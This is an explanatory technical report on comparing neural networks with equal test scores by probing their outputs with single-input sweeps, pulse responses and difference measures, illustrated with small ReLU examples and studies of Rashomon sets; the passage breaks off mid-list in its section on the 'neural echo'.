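# Comparing two trained neural networks with single-input sweeps, impulse responses and output-difference maps

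## Why networks with equal test scores are compared by probing them

Single-input sweeps, impulse responses and output-difference maps are ways to compare two trained neural networks by their outputs alone, without examining their weights or activations. Both networks receive the same inputs, one after another, and their outputs are compared each time. Engineers, economists, statisticians and Earth scientists developed these methods separately for their own problems, and the literature has no settled name for using them together.

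The usual way to compare two networks is to give both the same test and see which scores higher, which is simpler than probing them. But networks with equal or nearly equal scores are often not interchangeable.

### What a test score fixes and what it leaves open

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. Training adjusts the multipliers, called weights, until the outputs come close to the known answers in a set of examples. After training, the weights no longer change, so the network is a mathematical function that gives one output for each input. An image classifier, for example, maps a grid of pixel values to a label. The function has an output for every input of the right format, including many that nobody has tested.

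A test checks a finite number of those values. The tester keeps some examples out of training, compares the network's outputs on them with the right answers, and averages the errors. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a guarantee about average performance on future data from the same source as the training data. Two networks with the same score can therefore differ on inputs unlike those in the test. They can also differ on the test inputs if their average errors are equal.

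Test data usually leave a very large part of the input space uncovered. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of physics tests for models of rainfall and rivers, gives an example. If the state of a river catchment is described by six quantities, each divided into ten ranges, there are a million possible combinations. Forty years of daily records contain 14,610 days, so they cover at most 1.5% of those combinations. This figure exaggerates the gap, because some of the missing combinations never occur in nature, such as deep snow in a heatwave. Still, the data support, meaning the region of input space where real or training inputs occur, is a small part of the whole, and the test score doesn't measure how a network behaves outside it.

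D'Amour and colleagues use a standard epidemic model, not a neural network, to show how models that fit the same data equally well can make different predictions beyond it. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, almost everybody is still susceptible and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2, so the two settings fit the first weeks equally well. At the peak, however, about 30% of the population is infected at once with the ten-day illness, compared with under 5% with the two-day illness. D'Amour and colleagues show a pair of fits whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

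Models with equal scores can also differ in the middle of the data. *Performance is not enough* (Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) mainly presents four models with identical scores, but it adds a two-model case that can be checked by hand. Both models predict a curve that rises steeply through zero and then flattens, for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. One is a straight line, 1.27x. The other is a step that gives −0.73 for negative inputs and 0.73 for positive ones. Their mean squared errors are exactly equal, at about 0.041, and a larger test set would only confirm the tie because it is a property of the two models. Yet at x = 0.1, the line predicts 0.13 and the step predicts 0.73.

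Two networks have equal scores on a test when their average errors match. They are equal functions when their outputs match at every input. Equal functions always get equal scores, but networks with equal scores can still be different functions. Scores that are merely close are even weaker evidence that two networks are the same function. For example, Li and colleagues fitted a water model with a hidden 15% leak, and it scores 0.93, while a watertight one scores 0.97.

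### How far apart equally good networks are

One reason to compare networks by probing them is that the same training recipe can produce different networks. A recipe consists of the architecture (how many units a network has and how they connect), the data, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). It leaves some choices to chance, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices in one training run, and changing it generally produces a different network even when the recipe stays the same.

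D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, but two copies gave different labels to 16% of the images on average. Two classifiers can disagree on an image only if at least one of them is wrong, so with error rates near 24%, they could have disagreed on anywhere from zero to about 48% of the images. On ObjectNet, a test set that shows familiar objects in unusual settings, disagreement rose to 51%, partly because the copies made more errors there, with accuracy of only about 26%.

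The statistician Leo Breiman called this situation the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the Akira Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe one event in very different ways. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose performance on a task is nearly equal to the best. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, define it, in slightly different notation, as

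R(ε) = { h : L(h) ≤ L* + ε }

where h is a model from some family, L(h) is its error on held-out data, L* is the lowest error that any model in the family reaches, and ε is the tolerance. Computing this set exactly for a neural network is generally out of the question, because the weights can vary continuously. Apicella and colleagues train a pool of 100 networks instead and keep those within ε of the best one in the pool.

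Apicella and colleagues' pools of small image classifiers averaged about 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs. At least two networks in the set disagreed on up to about half of the test images. An image counts even if only one network in a hundred disagrees, so this figure is bound to be higher than a pairwise one like the 16% for ResNet-50. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier set of clothing pictures, the share of images with any disagreement typically stayed below 20%. Apicella and colleagues conclude that the members of a Rashomon set are not interchangeable.

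Language models trained with different recipes also disagree on individual questions. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that, among models scoring above 60% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of about 12,000 questions, any two give different answers to 16% to 38% of the questions.

Networks with equal test scores sometimes compute nearly the same function. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), 50 networks trained on a problem from number theory agree on 99.2% of test predictions on average, and every pair agrees on more than 98.8%, although their weights are very different. On the test data, at least, they seem to compute one function with small individual errors. Since networks with equal scores can also compute quite different functions, each pair has to be checked.

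### Probing with chosen inputs

Counting disagreements on the test set reveals more than comparing accuracy, which, as *Rashomon Alignment* (2026) points out, does not show whether two models err in the same regions. But it finds differences only where somebody has collected data. Black-box probing can also find differences elsewhere, because the experimenter chooses artificial inputs and records both networks' outputs. It is called "black-box" because it uses only inputs and outputs. Such a probe is a "stress test", the term D'Amour and colleagues use for evaluations that observe a model's outputs on specially designed inputs.

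Artificial inputs do not need labels, so they can be used to compare two networks where no labelled examples exist. Without labels, however, a difference between the outputs does not show which network is wrong. Artificial inputs can also be changed one number at a time, so any change in a network's output is due to that number. Pairs of inputs that differ in only one number are rare in real data, where everything tends to change at once.

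Most probes start from a baseline input, which gives the values of all the inputs that the probe doesn't change. A single-input sweep plots a network's output as one input varies over a range and the others stay at the baseline. A pulse is a brief change to one input, and the impulse response is the output with the pulse minus the output without it, tracked over time or space. A difference surface is one network's output minus the other's, plotted over a grid of two inputs.

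Two networks small enough to work through by hand will serve as the running example. Both use the ReLU, a function that returns its argument if the argument is positive and zero otherwise. So ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Large networks commonly contain thousands of these, and they make a network piecewise linear, that is, assembled from flat pieces that meet at creases. The two networks are

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2)

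g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2)

Network f has two internal units, one for each input, and adds their results. Network g has a single unit that receives the sum of the inputs. At the point (1, 1) they agree:

f(1, 1) = ReLU(1) + ReLU(1) = 2

g(1, 1) = ReLU(2) = 2

At (1, −1) they do not:

f(1, −1) = ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1 + 0 = 1

g(1, −1) = ReLU(0) = 0

In f, the ReLU removes the −1 before the addition. In g, the −1 gets into the sum and cancels the 1.

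Suppose every example in a test set has two positive inputs, like (1, 1). The ReLUs would change nothing, so f and g would both add their inputs and get the same score, whatever the right answers were. More examples of the same kind would not help, because matching outputs prove only that the networks agree at the points tested. One probe at (1, −1) proves that f and g are different functions, because their outputs differ there. The difference may be harmless if x2 is, say, an amount of rainfall, which is never negative.

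### Where the probes come from

The pulse comes from engineering, where engineers test a filter or a loudspeaker by sending in a very short signal and recording the output. If the system is linear and its behaviour does not change over time, that recording is enough to predict the output for any input. Macroeconomists borrowed the idea to trace how an economy responds to a shock, such as a change in tax rates. Neural networks are not linear in general, so the response to a single pulse is much less useful for predicting their other outputs.

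Sweeps have a longer published history in sensitivity analysis, the study of how a mathematical model's output depends on its inputs, where they are called one-factor-at-a-time analysis. Tarantola and Saltelli, in *Sensitivity Analysis should go Global*, describe the method as varying one input while the others stay at "some baseline, or nominal, value", and this report uses "baseline" in the same sense. The method has a poor reputation among specialists. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) calls it the most popular practice in the literature and gives a geometric proof that it is inefficient. That objection is serious for anyone who wants to survey a model's whole input space. It matters less for comparing two networks, because a single sweep that comes out differently is enough to show that the networks differ. But it applies fully if someone takes matching sweeps as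 evidence that the two networks compute the same function.

Statisticians draw similar curves to understand complicated regression models. Fox, in *Effect Displays in R for Generalised Linear Models*, varies some predictors and fixes the others at typical values, such as the mean or median. Biecek and colleagues note that partial dependence extends these effect plots to a broader class of predictive models, including neural networks. Partial dependence is the average of many single-input sweeps whose baselines come from the data. The difference surface is a simple subtraction and needs no such precedent.

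### What a comparison is for

One reason to probe networks with equal test scores is to choose between them. Biecek and Samek (2024) argue in *Position* that if every model in a Rashomon set is good, a developer can select among them on other grounds, such as robustness, compatibility with expert knowledge, or less discrimination. Probes can check whether a network agrees with expert knowledge. For example, one of the rules in HydroTuring is that warmer air with the same rain must lower runoff. If predicted runoff falls as temperature rises in one network but increases in an equally accurate one, the first is clearly the better choice.

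Another reason to compare networks is to check a retrained model against its predecessor, which Biecek and Samek describe as setting a challenger against the current champion. A new version with a higher overall score can still get things wrong that the old one got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call these cases negative flips and count them for five updates within families of fairly small open-weight language models. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the tasks in the comparison, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those. Sheng and Lu could count flips because the tasks come with an answer key. Probes can find changes on inputs that have no answer key, but they don't show whether a change is for better or worse.

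The last use is testing whether an architecture changes what a network learns. Two networks trained from different seeds of the same recipe already differ, so the experimenter needs several seeds of each architecture. *Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations* (2026) gives the same pulse of rain to a GRU, a general-purpose recurrent network with a memory, and to LandWM, a model whose structure conserves water. The two err in opposite directions. LandWM learned to send more of the rain on a patch of land to runoff when the neighbouring patches are also wet. A recurrent network like the GRU can instead learn that only regional rain wets the soil. This shortcut works on real storms, which are wide, but fails when the experimenter applies rain to one patch alone.

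## Sweeping one input at a time

A single-input sweep is the simplest of these probes. For a network F with d inputs, it takes five steps:

1. Choose a baseline b, which has one value for each input: b1, b2, and so on up to bd.
2. Choose the input i to vary and the range to cover.
3. Place m grid points along that range, usually at equal distances.
4. For each grid point t, put t in place of the baseline's i-th value, leave the other inputs alone, and run the network.
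5. Record the output and plot it against t.

The recorded curve is

s_i(t; b) = F(b1, …, t, …, bd), with t in the i-th place

To compare two networks, the experimenter uses the same baseline and grid for both and draws the two curves on the same axes. In explainable machine learning, such a curve is usually called a ceteris-paribus profile, from the Latin for "other things equal". Biecek and Burzykowski, in *Ceteris Paribus Profiles*, consider comparing two or more models one of its most interesting uses. In *Ceteris Paribus Plots*, a textbook chapter on the method, the grid runs from the smallest to the largest value in the data, and a dot marks the baseline's own value. The dot is useful because the artificial inputs tend to become less realistic further from it.

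Sweeping all d inputs over m grid points each takes d × m evaluations per network. With 20 inputs and 50 grid points, that is 1,000 evaluations, or 2,000 for a pair of networks, which takes little compute. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the same grid would need about 7.5 million evaluations per network. Changing a single pixel also rarely affects the output much.

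### Reading the curve

*Ceteris Paribus Plots* compares four models that predict how many bicycles people will rent, given the weather and the season. When temperature varies and everything else stays fixed, the linear model gives a straight line and the decision tree gives a single jump. The curves for the random forest and the support vector machine rise smoothly and flatten out on hot days, with the support vector machine's curve dipping slightly at the highest temperatures. None of these models is a neural network, but networks produce the same shapes.

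The slope of a curve is the change in output per unit of input, so a steeper curve means a stronger response. Where the curve flattens, the response has saturated, and raising the input further no longer changes the output. A curve has a threshold if the output responds little up to some input value and clearly beyond it. Two networks can have thresholds at different input values, which matters a lot if the output is, for example, a flood warning.

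The slope can also change sign. In their paper on *NeuralSens*, a software package for analysing small neural networks, Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022) trained a network to predict daily electricity demand in Madrid. In the cold months, its predictions fall as temperature rises, because people need less heating, while in the hot months they rise with temperature, because people turn on the air conditioning. Averaging the slope over the year would hide most of this change.

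In a ReLU network, every sweep consists of straight pieces joined at kinks, points where the slope changes abruptly because some internal unit switches between zero and a positive value. A kink may therefore just be how the network approximates a smooth bend, and needn't correspond to anything in the world.

### What the grid and the range can hide

A sweep gives outputs only at the grid points, and the plotting software draws lines between them, so any feature narrower than the spacing can disappear. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found an example in a network for ACAS Xu, a system that advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. They varied the distance to an intruding aircraft in a head-on encounter. In one stretch, the network advised "weak left" at every sampled distance, but a band of "strong left" lay between the samples.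 They point out that nobody knows in advance how dense the samples need to be.

Their alternative, ExactLine, finds every kink along a line. As the input moves along a straight line, the sum entering a first-layer ReLU changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once, and simple proportion gives the crossing point. If the sum is −3 at one end of the line and 1 at the other, the unit switches on three quarters of the way along. Between crossings the whole layer is linear, so the same calculation works for the next layer, piece by piece. ExactLine often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units, but it needs the weights. Someone who has only the outputs can double the number of grid points and check whether the curve changes, though the finer grid can still miss a kink.

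There can be far more kinks than grid points. Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, proved that a very wide ReLU network with one input and random weights has, on average, about as many kinks as hidden units. The result is relevant to sweeps because fixing all inputs but one leaves a one-input network, since the fixed inputs only add constants inside the first layer. A network with two hidden layers of 500 units each would have about 1,000 kinks. If the constants inside the units have a standard deviation of 1, their formulas place about 550 between −1 and 1. A 50-point grid over that range has 49 gaps, with an average of about eleven kinks in each. Most of these would be too slight to see, because one unit among hundreds contributes little to the output. Training changes the weights, though, and the theorem does not cover trained networks.

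A coarse grid can also produce features that don't exist. If a network's output jumps between two neighbouring grid points, the line connecting them shows a ramp instead. If the output has a ripple that repeats every 0.9 units and the grid points are 1 unit apart, the plot will show a wave that repeats every 9 units.

The choice of range causes similar problems. A sweep of ReLU(t) from 0 to 5 is a straight line, and the kink appears only if the range includes negative values. A very wide range can put much of the curve outside the data support, where even large differences between two networks may not matter. *Ceteris Paribus Plots* gives the example of raising the temperature to 30 degrees Celsius while the season stays at winter.

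### Summaries of the slopes

With 20 inputs, a single baseline gives 20 pairs of curves to inspect, so an experimenter may want to reduce each input to a few numbers. NeuralSens does this with partial derivatives. The partial derivative of the output with respect to input i at a data point is the slope of the sweep through that point, measured at the point's own value of input i. The package computes it from the weights. Without the weights, an experimenter can estimate it by moving the input slightly up and down and dividing the change in output by the change in input.

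Pizarroso and colleagues calculate the slope at every data point and report the mean and the standard deviation. If both are near zero, the input has no effect. If the mean is clearly different from zero and the standard deviation is near zero, the slope is about the same everywhere and the effect is linear. They take a standard deviation clearly above zero as a sign of a nonlinear effect, whatever the mean is.

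They tested these rules on artificial data in which the right answer was Y = X1² − 0.5·X2 plus a little noise. A third input, X3, had no effect. A network with ten hidden units gave these results:

| Input | Mean slope | Standard deviation | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | −0.005 | 1.945 | curved |
| X2 | −0.486 | 0.067 | linear, slope −0.5 |
| X3 | −0.003 | 0.030 | none |

The true slope for X1 is 2·X1. Since X1 is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the slope should average 0 and have a standard deviation of 2, which is close to what the network gives. Anyone looking only at the mean would conclude that X1 has no effect, but it has the largest effect of the three inputs. The slope for X2 has a true standard deviation of zero, but the network's is 0.067, and Pizarroso and colleagues have no agreed cut-off below which a value counts as zero.

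They also argue that any network that predicts precisely enough will have the same slopes, whatever its structure or training. In their test, with 50 networks at each of three sizes, the summaries barely varied once the networks had enough hidden units. This is good evidence for the claim on a smooth problem with plenty of data, but the claim isn't true in general. Adding a ripple of 0.01·sin(1000t) to a network changes its output by at most 0.01, which hardly affects its score, but changes its slope by up to 10. The straight line and the step function with equal errors are a more ordinary counterexample, because the line's slope is 1.27 everywhere and the step's is zero except at the jump.

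Another weakness of averages is that they can bury an input that matters only in a small region. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, deal with this by using a whole family of averages. For slopes s_1 to s_N at N data points, they compute

M(α) = ( (|s_1|^α + … + |s_N|^α) / N )^(1/α)

and plot it as α rises from 1. This plot is the alpha-curve. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean of the absolute slopes. At α = 2 it is the root mean square. As α grows, the largest slopes dominate more and more, and in the limit M(α) is simply the largest absolute slope in the data.

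Suppose input A has a slope of 1 at all of 100 data points, and input B has a slope of 10 at one point and 0 at the other 99. The alpha-curve for A is flat at 1. For B it starts at 0.1, reaches 1 at α = 2 and about 7.5 at α = 16, and approaches 10 as α grows. A is therefore ten times as important as B by the ordinary mean, but only a tenth as important by the maximum. Rankings also change with α on real data. In a network that predicts diabetes progression from ten measurements on 442 patients, blood pressure moves from fifth place at low α to second at high α.

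A high maximum slope doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. The main artificial example for alpha-curves is Y = X1² + 2·X2 + (1/10)·∛X3, where the cube root is extremely steep near zero. Averages rank X3 as almost irrelevant, but its alpha-curve rises sharply for α above 4. Yet moving X3 from −0.001 to 0.001, across the steepest part, changes Y by only 0.02. The theory behind the method also doesn't cover this example, because it assumes a twice-differentiable function and the cube root has no finite slope at zero. ReLU networks violate that assumption too, at their kinks, but their slopes are well defined at almost all data points.

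Neither kind of summary can distinguish a curved effect from an interaction, which is the difference between the effect of changing inputs together and the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. The functions x1² and 2·x1·x2 are an example when the two inputs are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on zero. Their slopes with respect to x1 are 2·x1 and 2·x2, which have the same distribution over the data and therefore the same mean, standard deviation and alpha-curve. Yet the first function is curved in x1 and has no interaction, while the second is a straight line in x1 for any fixed x2. Both would count as nonlinear under the NeuralSens rule.

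Pizarroso and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for alpha-curves. It also affects the Morris method, an older technique that steps one input from many starting points and records how the output changes. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) notes that the method does not distinguish between higher-order effects and interactions, either of which can make the step effects vary. The original sweeps separate x1² from 2·x1·x2, because the first gives a parabola and the second a straight line. The summaries lose this information because they pool slopes from different places.

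### Measuring the distance between two curves

The most direct way to compare two sweeps is to subtract one network's output from the other's at each grid point. The largest gap is easy to interpret because it is in the units of the output, and its location is the input at which the networks disagree most. *Exploration of the Rashomon Set Assists Trustworthy Explanations for Medical Data* (Kobylińska, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2023) uses three other distances. The first is the square root of the squared gap summed over the range. The second is the same calculation applied to the difference between the slopes. The third, which the paper proposes, is the Profile Disparity Index (PDI), the share of the range over which the two slopes have different signs, with zero counted as a separate sign.

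These distances can disagree completely. The table gives them for four pairs of curves on the range from −1 to 1. The last pair is the line and the step.

| Pair of curves | Largest gap | Squared-gap distance | Slope distance | PDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t and t + 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| t and 2t | 1 | 0.82 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 0.1t and −0.1t | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 1.27t and the step of ±0.73 | 0.73 | 0.54 | no finite value | 1 |

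A PDI of zero means only that the curves rise and fall together, and they may still be far apart. A PDI of 1 can come from two nearly flat curves whose tiny slopes have opposite signs. In the last row, both curves rise from left to right, but the step is flat almost everywhere, and the PDI counts a zero slope as different from a positive one. Kobylińska and colleagues saw the same problem when comparing the distances on eight kinds of artificial curve pairs. The PDI separated similar from opposite trends well, but was high for a stepped curve and a straight line with the same trend. They conclude that no single distance is best. For two networks, it makes sense to report both the largest gap and a slope measure, and to look at the curves.

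### Picking out the most dissimilar models

Kobylińska and colleagues built these distances into an algorithm, Rashomon_DETECT, which searches a Rashomon set for the models that behave most differently. It first selects a reference model, usually the one with the best score. For every other model in the set, it measures the distance between that model's curve and the reference model's for each input, then averages over the inputs. It selects the model with the largest average. It then adds the model with the largest average distance to all those selected so far, and repeats this step until it has as many models as the user asked for. The curves are partial dependence curves, which average many sweeps, but the algorithm would work equally well with sweeps from a single baseline.

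The method came from a study that tried to predict which adults with hemophagocytic lymphohistiocytosis, a rare and often fatal syndrome of extreme inflammation, would be alive six months after diagnosis. The researchers had 19 measurements on each of 101 patients. Their best model, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), reached an AUC of 0.81 on the test data. The AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen survivor as more likely to survive than a randomly chosen patient who died. Five more random forests and four gradient boosting models, which add up many small trees, scored above 0.77.

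Every gradient boosting model differed more from the best random forest than the other random forests did, and the algorithm selected two gradient boosting models to go with the best random forest. The three models differed most on platelet count and on APTT, a measure of how long blood takes to clot, with PDI values above 50% for both. All three predicted worse survival when platelets were very low, a level at which bleeding can kill. At higher platelet counts, the random forest's curve soon flattened while the other two kept changing. For APTT, the gradient boosting models predicted a 70% to 80% chance of survival for patients with normal clotting, falling quickly to below 60% when clotting took longer than 40 seconds. Kobylińska and colleagues consider this medically sensible and prefer how these two models handle APTT, even though the random forest had the higher score.

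With so few patients, the difference between 0.77 and 0.81 could easily be chance, so the ranking by score was weak and medical knowledge is a reasonable way to choose a model. The PDI values need some caution because models made of decision trees produce stepped curves, and a flat stretch in one curve counts as a disagreement whenever the other curve slopes. This happened with platelets, where the random forest levelled off, so the 50% figure doesn't mean that the curves sloped in opposite directions over half the range.

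The algorithm also found dissimilar models in four other medical datasets. The most dissimilar pair had an average PDI of 0.42 in both the COVID and liver disease datasets, 0.37 in the diabetes dataset and 0.19 in the heart disease dataset. All of the final models were random forests or gradient boosting models, so these results show that the method can find differences, but not how much two neural networks would differ. Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) ran a broader test in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*. They drew a confidence band around the average curve of the near-best models. In 15 of the 29 datasets with a result, the band covered less than 70% of the best model's curve.

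### Two different networks with identical sweeps

*Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) computes partial dependence for every model in a Rashomon set and treats matching curves as strong evidence that an effect is real and not a quirk of one model. Matching curves are some evidence of that, although models trained on the same data can share a mistake. They are much weaker evidence that the models compute the same function, as the two small ReLU networks in the first section show.

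Take f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) and g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2), with the baseline (0, 0). Sweeping x1 gives

f(t, 0) = ReLU(t) + ReLU(0) = ReLU(t)

g(t, 0) = ReLU(t + 0) = ReLU(t)

The two curves are identical. Both networks treat their inputs symmetrically, so sweeping x2 gives the same curve again. The largest gap, the squared-gap distance, the slope distance and the PDI are all zero. A finer grid or a wider range would not reveal a difference, because the curves agree at every value of t. Yet the networks give different outputs at (1, −1), where f is 1 and g is 0.

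The sweeps miss this because they cover only the lines x2 = 0 and x1 = 0, and the point (1, −1) is on neither. If the inputs did not interact, the outputs on those lines would determine the whole function. The output at any point would be the output at the baseline (0, 0), which is 0 here, plus the change from each sweep. Setting x1 to 1 raises the output by 1, and setting x2 to −1 leaves it unchanged, so the prediction for (1, −1) is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. This is correct for f, which is a sum of separate effects. It is too high by 1 for g, because g has an interaction of −1 at that point and neither sweep changes both inputs together.

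## Following the response to a single pulse

A pulse, unlike a sweep, changes the input only briefly, and the experimenter then follows the output until the effect dies away. Pulses are useful for networks with memory and for networks that run in a loop, such as weather models, which take their last forecast as the next input. They also work on networks that turn one image into another, where the effect of changing one pixel spreads across the picture.

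The experiment pairs a control run with a copy that differs from it in one input. Subtracting the control's output from the copy's gives the impulse response.

### Why one pulse is enough for a linear system

In a linear system, doubling the input doubles the output. The response to two inputs together is also the sum of the responses to each alone, a property called superposition. A system is shift-invariant if delaying the input delays the output by the same amount and doesn't otherwise change it.

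Suppose a pulse of size 1 gives outputs of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 at successive time steps and nothing afterwards. The task is to predict the output when the input is 2 at time 0 and 3 at time 1. This input is just two pulses, one of them larger and the other larger and later, so their responses can be scaled, shifted and added:

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
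| Response to the 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Output | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |

If h_k is the impulse response k steps after the pulse and x_t is the input at time t, the output is

y_t = h_0·x_t + h_1·x_{t−1} + h_2·x_{t−2} + …

Every input to a linear shift-invariant system is a series of pulses of various sizes, so the impulse response determines the output for every input. Two such systems with the same impulse response are therefore the same function, and one pulse is enough to compare them. A linear system that is not shift-invariant needs a separate pulse for each time or place, and a system with several inputs needs one for each input, but the number of pulses is still limited.

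Networks usually add constants as well. A constant cancels when one half of a paired run is subtracted from the other, so two networks whose outputs always differ by 1 have identical impulse responses. Comparing the networks' control runs reveals the difference.

### What changes in a nonlinear network

Superposition fails in the small network g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2). At the baseline (−0.5, 0), the sum entering the ReLU is −0.5 and the output is 0. Adding pulses of different sizes to x1 gives

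| Pulse | Response | Prediction by scaling the response to the pulse of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

The local slope in x1 is 0 because a small change leaves the sum negative. A pulse of 1 raises the sum above zero and produces a response of 0.5, while doubling the pulse triples the response. A negative pulse has no effect. From the baseline (1, 0), however, pulses of −1, 1 and 2 give responses of −1, 1 and 2, so the same network looks linear.

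A network with a memory behaves in the same way, but the effects last longer. Take a single unit whose state is

h_t = ReLU(0.8·h_{t−1} + x_t)

If the input has always been 0, the state is 0. A pulse of 1 then gives the response 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, while a pulse of −1 has no effect. If the input has been 1 for a long time, the state has settled at 5, and a pulse of −1 gives the exact negative of the response to a pulse of 1. But a pulse of −10 gives −5, −4, −3.2 and so on, half of what scaling up the response to −1 would predict, because the state can't fall below zero.

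One impulse response therefore describes a nonlinear network only for one pulse from one starting state. Someone comparing two networks should try pulses of several sizes and both signs. The starting state matters just as much. The network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) responds exactly as g does to every pulse on x1 from (−0.5, 0), but a pulse of 2 on x1 from (−0.5, −1) gives 1.5 in f and 0.5 in g.

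### Impulse responses when the future is random

Economists also had to account for the random shocks that hit an economy all the time. Gouriéroux and Lee (2025), in *Identification of Impulse Response Functions for Nonlinear Dynamic Models*, write the state of the economy as a function of the previous state and a new random shock. They add δ to one shock, follow the paths with and without this addition under the same later shocks, and subtract the baseline path from the shocked one.

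In a linear model, the later shocks cancel. If y_t = 0.8·y_{t−1} + ε_t, where ε_t is the random shock, the difference between the two paths after h steps is 0.8^h·δ, whatever happens before or after the pulse. In a nonlinear model, the later shocks generally do not cancel because they can push the two paths to states where the model reacts differently, so the response is random even when the starting state is known.

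The standard solution is the generalised impulse response, which Koop, Pesaran and Potter introduced in 1996. It is a difference between two conditional expectations, meaning averages over everything that could still happen, given what is already known. Virolainen (2026), in *A fully nonlinear structural vector autoregressive model identified via independent innovation analysis*, defines it in nearly these terms:

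GIRF(h, δ, history) = E[ y_{t+h} | shock of size δ at time t, history ] − E[ y_{t+h} | history ]

Virolainen estimates it by simulation:

1. Choose a history from the data.
2. Draw random shocks for the present and for every future step.
3. Run the model with these shocks.
4. Run it again with the same shocks, except that the shock of interest is set to δ at time t.
5. Subtract the first run from the second, repeat with new draws, and average the differences.

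A network without random draws follows only one path from each starting state, so the response is the difference between two paths, and no averaging is needed. Cabanilla and Go (2019) use this deterministic version in *Forecasting, Causality, and Impulse Response with Neural Vector Autoregressions*. They add a shock to the last observed value of one variable, let the network predict the next step, feed that prediction back in, and repeat. They then subtract the path the network produces without the shock.

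When a model includes random shocks, the response to a pulse depends on how the pulsed and control runs are defined. Suppose the output is ReLU(ε), where ε is a shock that is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the pulse is 0.5. The average output without a pulse is 0.5. Setting the shock to 0.5 also gives an output of 0.5, so the generalised impulse response is 0. Adding 0.5 to the random shock, as Gouriéroux and Lee do, gives 1.5 or 0, which averages 0.75, so the response is 0.25. Comparing a shock of 0.5 with no shock at all gives a response of 0.5. All three definitions agree in a linear model whose shocks average zero. *Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models* (2025) also warns that the baseline level of the shock may matter in nonlinear models. Two networks should therefore be compared under the same definition, and with the same random draws if they have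 any.

Virolainen applied the method to a small neural network that models US industrial production and the real oil price, using monthly data from 1974 to early 2026. For each month, the simulation started from the actual history and applied the oil price shock inferred by the model. Of these shocks, 212 were negative and 409 were positive. When the responses were rescaled to the same initial change in the oil price, negative shocks had somewhat stronger effects than positive ones. The effects were also stronger when industrial production had recently been growing slowly.

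Virolainen calls these asymmetries modest and points out that the comparison does not isolate the sign of the shock, because negative and positive shocks occurred in different months and so also differ in size and history. The published bands show how much the responses vary between months, but do not include uncertainty about the trained network. To isolate the effect of sign, an experimenter can apply both δ and −δ to every history, which is easy because the network can be run as often as needed.

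Other recent papers find nonlinear effects using models that are not neural networks. Ballarin (2025), in *Impulse Response Analysis of Structural Nonlinear Time Series Models*, fits flexible curves and simulates paths with and without the shock. When uncertainty about US interest rates rises by one standard deviation, the effect on industrial production is about 54% stronger than in a comparable linear model. *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model* (2025) finds that the contribution of global and regional shocks to the variance of inflation depends on the sign and size of the shock. *A Flexible Approach to Augmenting a Bayesian VAR with Nonlinear Factors* (2025) reports separate generalised responses for a small and a large shock, which is good practice for networks too.

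Ballarin objects that generalised impulse responses do not solve the identification problem of working out which shocks hit the economy. Gouriéroux and Lee show that once a model has two or more variables, many different sets of shocks can explain the same data equally well, and each set has its own impulse responses. This is much less of a problem for someone who probes a network, because the experimenter chooses the pulse. It becomes a problem again if the experimenter wants to use the network's response to draw conclusions about the economy.

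### The neural echo

An image filter can have a separate impulse response for each pixel. Wang, Gaa and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Echo*, extend this idea to neural networks. For a particular input x, they write the output as

output = S(x)·x + b(x)

where S(x) is a matrix and b(x) is an offset that collects the effects of the network's added constants, called biases. The matrix depends on the input, so the formula can describe a nonlinear network. For a ReLU network, the calculation goes as follows:

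1. Run the network on the actual input and record which ReLUs are on, meaning that the number entering them is positive.
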